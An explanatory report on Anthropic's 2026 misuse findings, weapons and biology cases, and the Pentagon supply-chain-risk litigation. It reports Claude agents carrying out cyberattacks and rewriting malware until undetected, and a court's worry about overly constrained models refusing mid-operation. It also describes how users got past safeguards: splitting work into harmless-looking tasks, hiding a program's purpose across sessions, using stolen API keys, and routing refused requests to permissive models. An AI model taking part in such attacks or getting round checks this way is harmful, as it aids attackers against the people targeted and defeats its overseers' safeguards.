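Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, when the September 2025 version of the policy was in force. According to Anthropic, every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had by then adopted the methods of the November campaign. In most of the cyber cases, Claude carried out or coordinated attacks itself. Anthropic had little evidence of the link between agents and cyberattacks when it revised the policy, but the link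 was now well documented.

One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until it was no longer detected. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

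Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organizations and ran AI agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products.

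Anthropic disrupted all these operations and, where appropriate, shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies. But banning accounts works poorly against attackers who use stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to Claude. Some of the ShinyHunters suspects stole such keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. These attacks at first appear to come from the key's rightful owner, who could lose access for something a thief did. This risk is greater under the November 2026 version, which lets Anthropic act on suspicion.

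Attackers can also get past the safeguards by splitting a job into small tasks that each look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance malware, but the safeguards were less reliable once the user split up the work this way.

### The weapons cases

The September 2026 report also describes six cases of work on conventional weapons. Anthropic found no sign that any of the users had deployed a finished weapon with Claude's help, but some had done much more than ask questions.

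| Users' location | What they used Claude for | What they produced or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test-fired rocket, which apparently failed |
| China | A system to intercept torpedoes | A specification, parts of the software and a proposal of over 200 pages |
| Russia | A swarm of attack drones | Software tested in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
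| China | Jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions of a targeting program, with a scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Tender documents, requests for quotes and plans to avoid European trade controls |
| China | Research on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings based on public information |

Anthropic found the first four cases through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. In all six cases, it banned the accounts it could link to the activity and used the findings to improve its safeguards.

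The Yemeni group used several copies of Claude Code in place of human engineers. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. The ban came too late to stop the program entirely, because the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

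The Russian drone developers wanted their software to choose targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so most of the activity Anthropic could see was innocent.

Both projects clearly broke the September 2025 rules on designing weapons and their delivery systems. The last two cases in the table fit those rules less well. The items the Russian buyer wanted included magnetometers, which hospitals and laboratories also use to measure magnetic fields. The weapons clauses covered getting around controls to acquire weapons or their precursors, and a magnetometer is arguably neither. Collecting public information about a microwave weapon is even further from designing one.

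These gaps made little difference to the outcome, because Anthropic also restricts where people may use Claude, under its Supported Regions Policy. It cited both policies when it banned the torpedo developer and the Russian buyer. Users in China and Russia break the regional rule whatever they ask for, so Anthropic could have closed the accounts in five of the six cases without the weapons rule. The weapons rule mattered more for deciding what to look for. When Anthropic published these cases, about a year after the revised rule took effect, it had recently added automated filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

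### Cases in biology

The biological cases were harder to judge. They involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The work could help people develop vaccines, but it was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the service so that more permissive models handled requests Claude would refuse.

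The filters worked better against a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. They blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest available. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

In another case, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used the much more capable Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters did not block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous.

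None of these three cases shows that anyone was developing a biological weapon, which is what the September 2025 clause prohibited. Anthropic could instead point to the false locations and hidden identities. If a university in a supported country had openly asked for the same help, the company would have had a much weaker argument under the weapons rule. The November 2026 wording covers changes to dangerous agents as well as weapons, which makes such a request easier to decide.

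Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. They are good evidence of what determined users try to do with Claude, but not of how often Anthropic enforces each rule or how much misuse it misses.

### What the government exception allows

All three versions of the policy contain the exception for certain government customers. Anthropic's arrangement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how broad the exception can be.

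According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov had its own usage policy, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

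These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Ordinary customers, by contrast, are subject to automated filters as well as the terms.

### The Pentagon dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage or spy on sensitive government systems.

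Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The dispute was about the Pentagon contract, not the public Usage Policy or its September 2025 weapons wording. Trump blurred the distinction by accusing Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its "Terms of Service". But the Pentagon already had its own, looser policy, and the two sides were exchanging drafts of contract language. In an April 2026 order, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said the dispute arose from Anthropic's refusal to "contractually authorize" the two uses.

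Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also said that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that the government should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan properly if a key supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Pentagon official Emil Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the military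 to call in real time for permission to make exceptions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but they are weaker grounds for treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract that "we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe he thought the company might sabotage military systems.

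On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down one of the two designations. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had not given it a proper chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. According to the evidence before her, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

A month later the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 supply chain security law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to retaliate against Anthropic for its views. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals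 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

The majority's worry about shutdowns confuses limits in a contract with refusals that Anthropic has trained into the model. A trained refusal can make the model stop working in a way that a contract clause cannot, but it would still be there if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause. The government could reply that a supplier that insists on limits in its contracts may also train them into its next model. That is a fair concern, but the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it and could reject one that refused too much.

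For now, the D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors run for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government and the order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

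On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).
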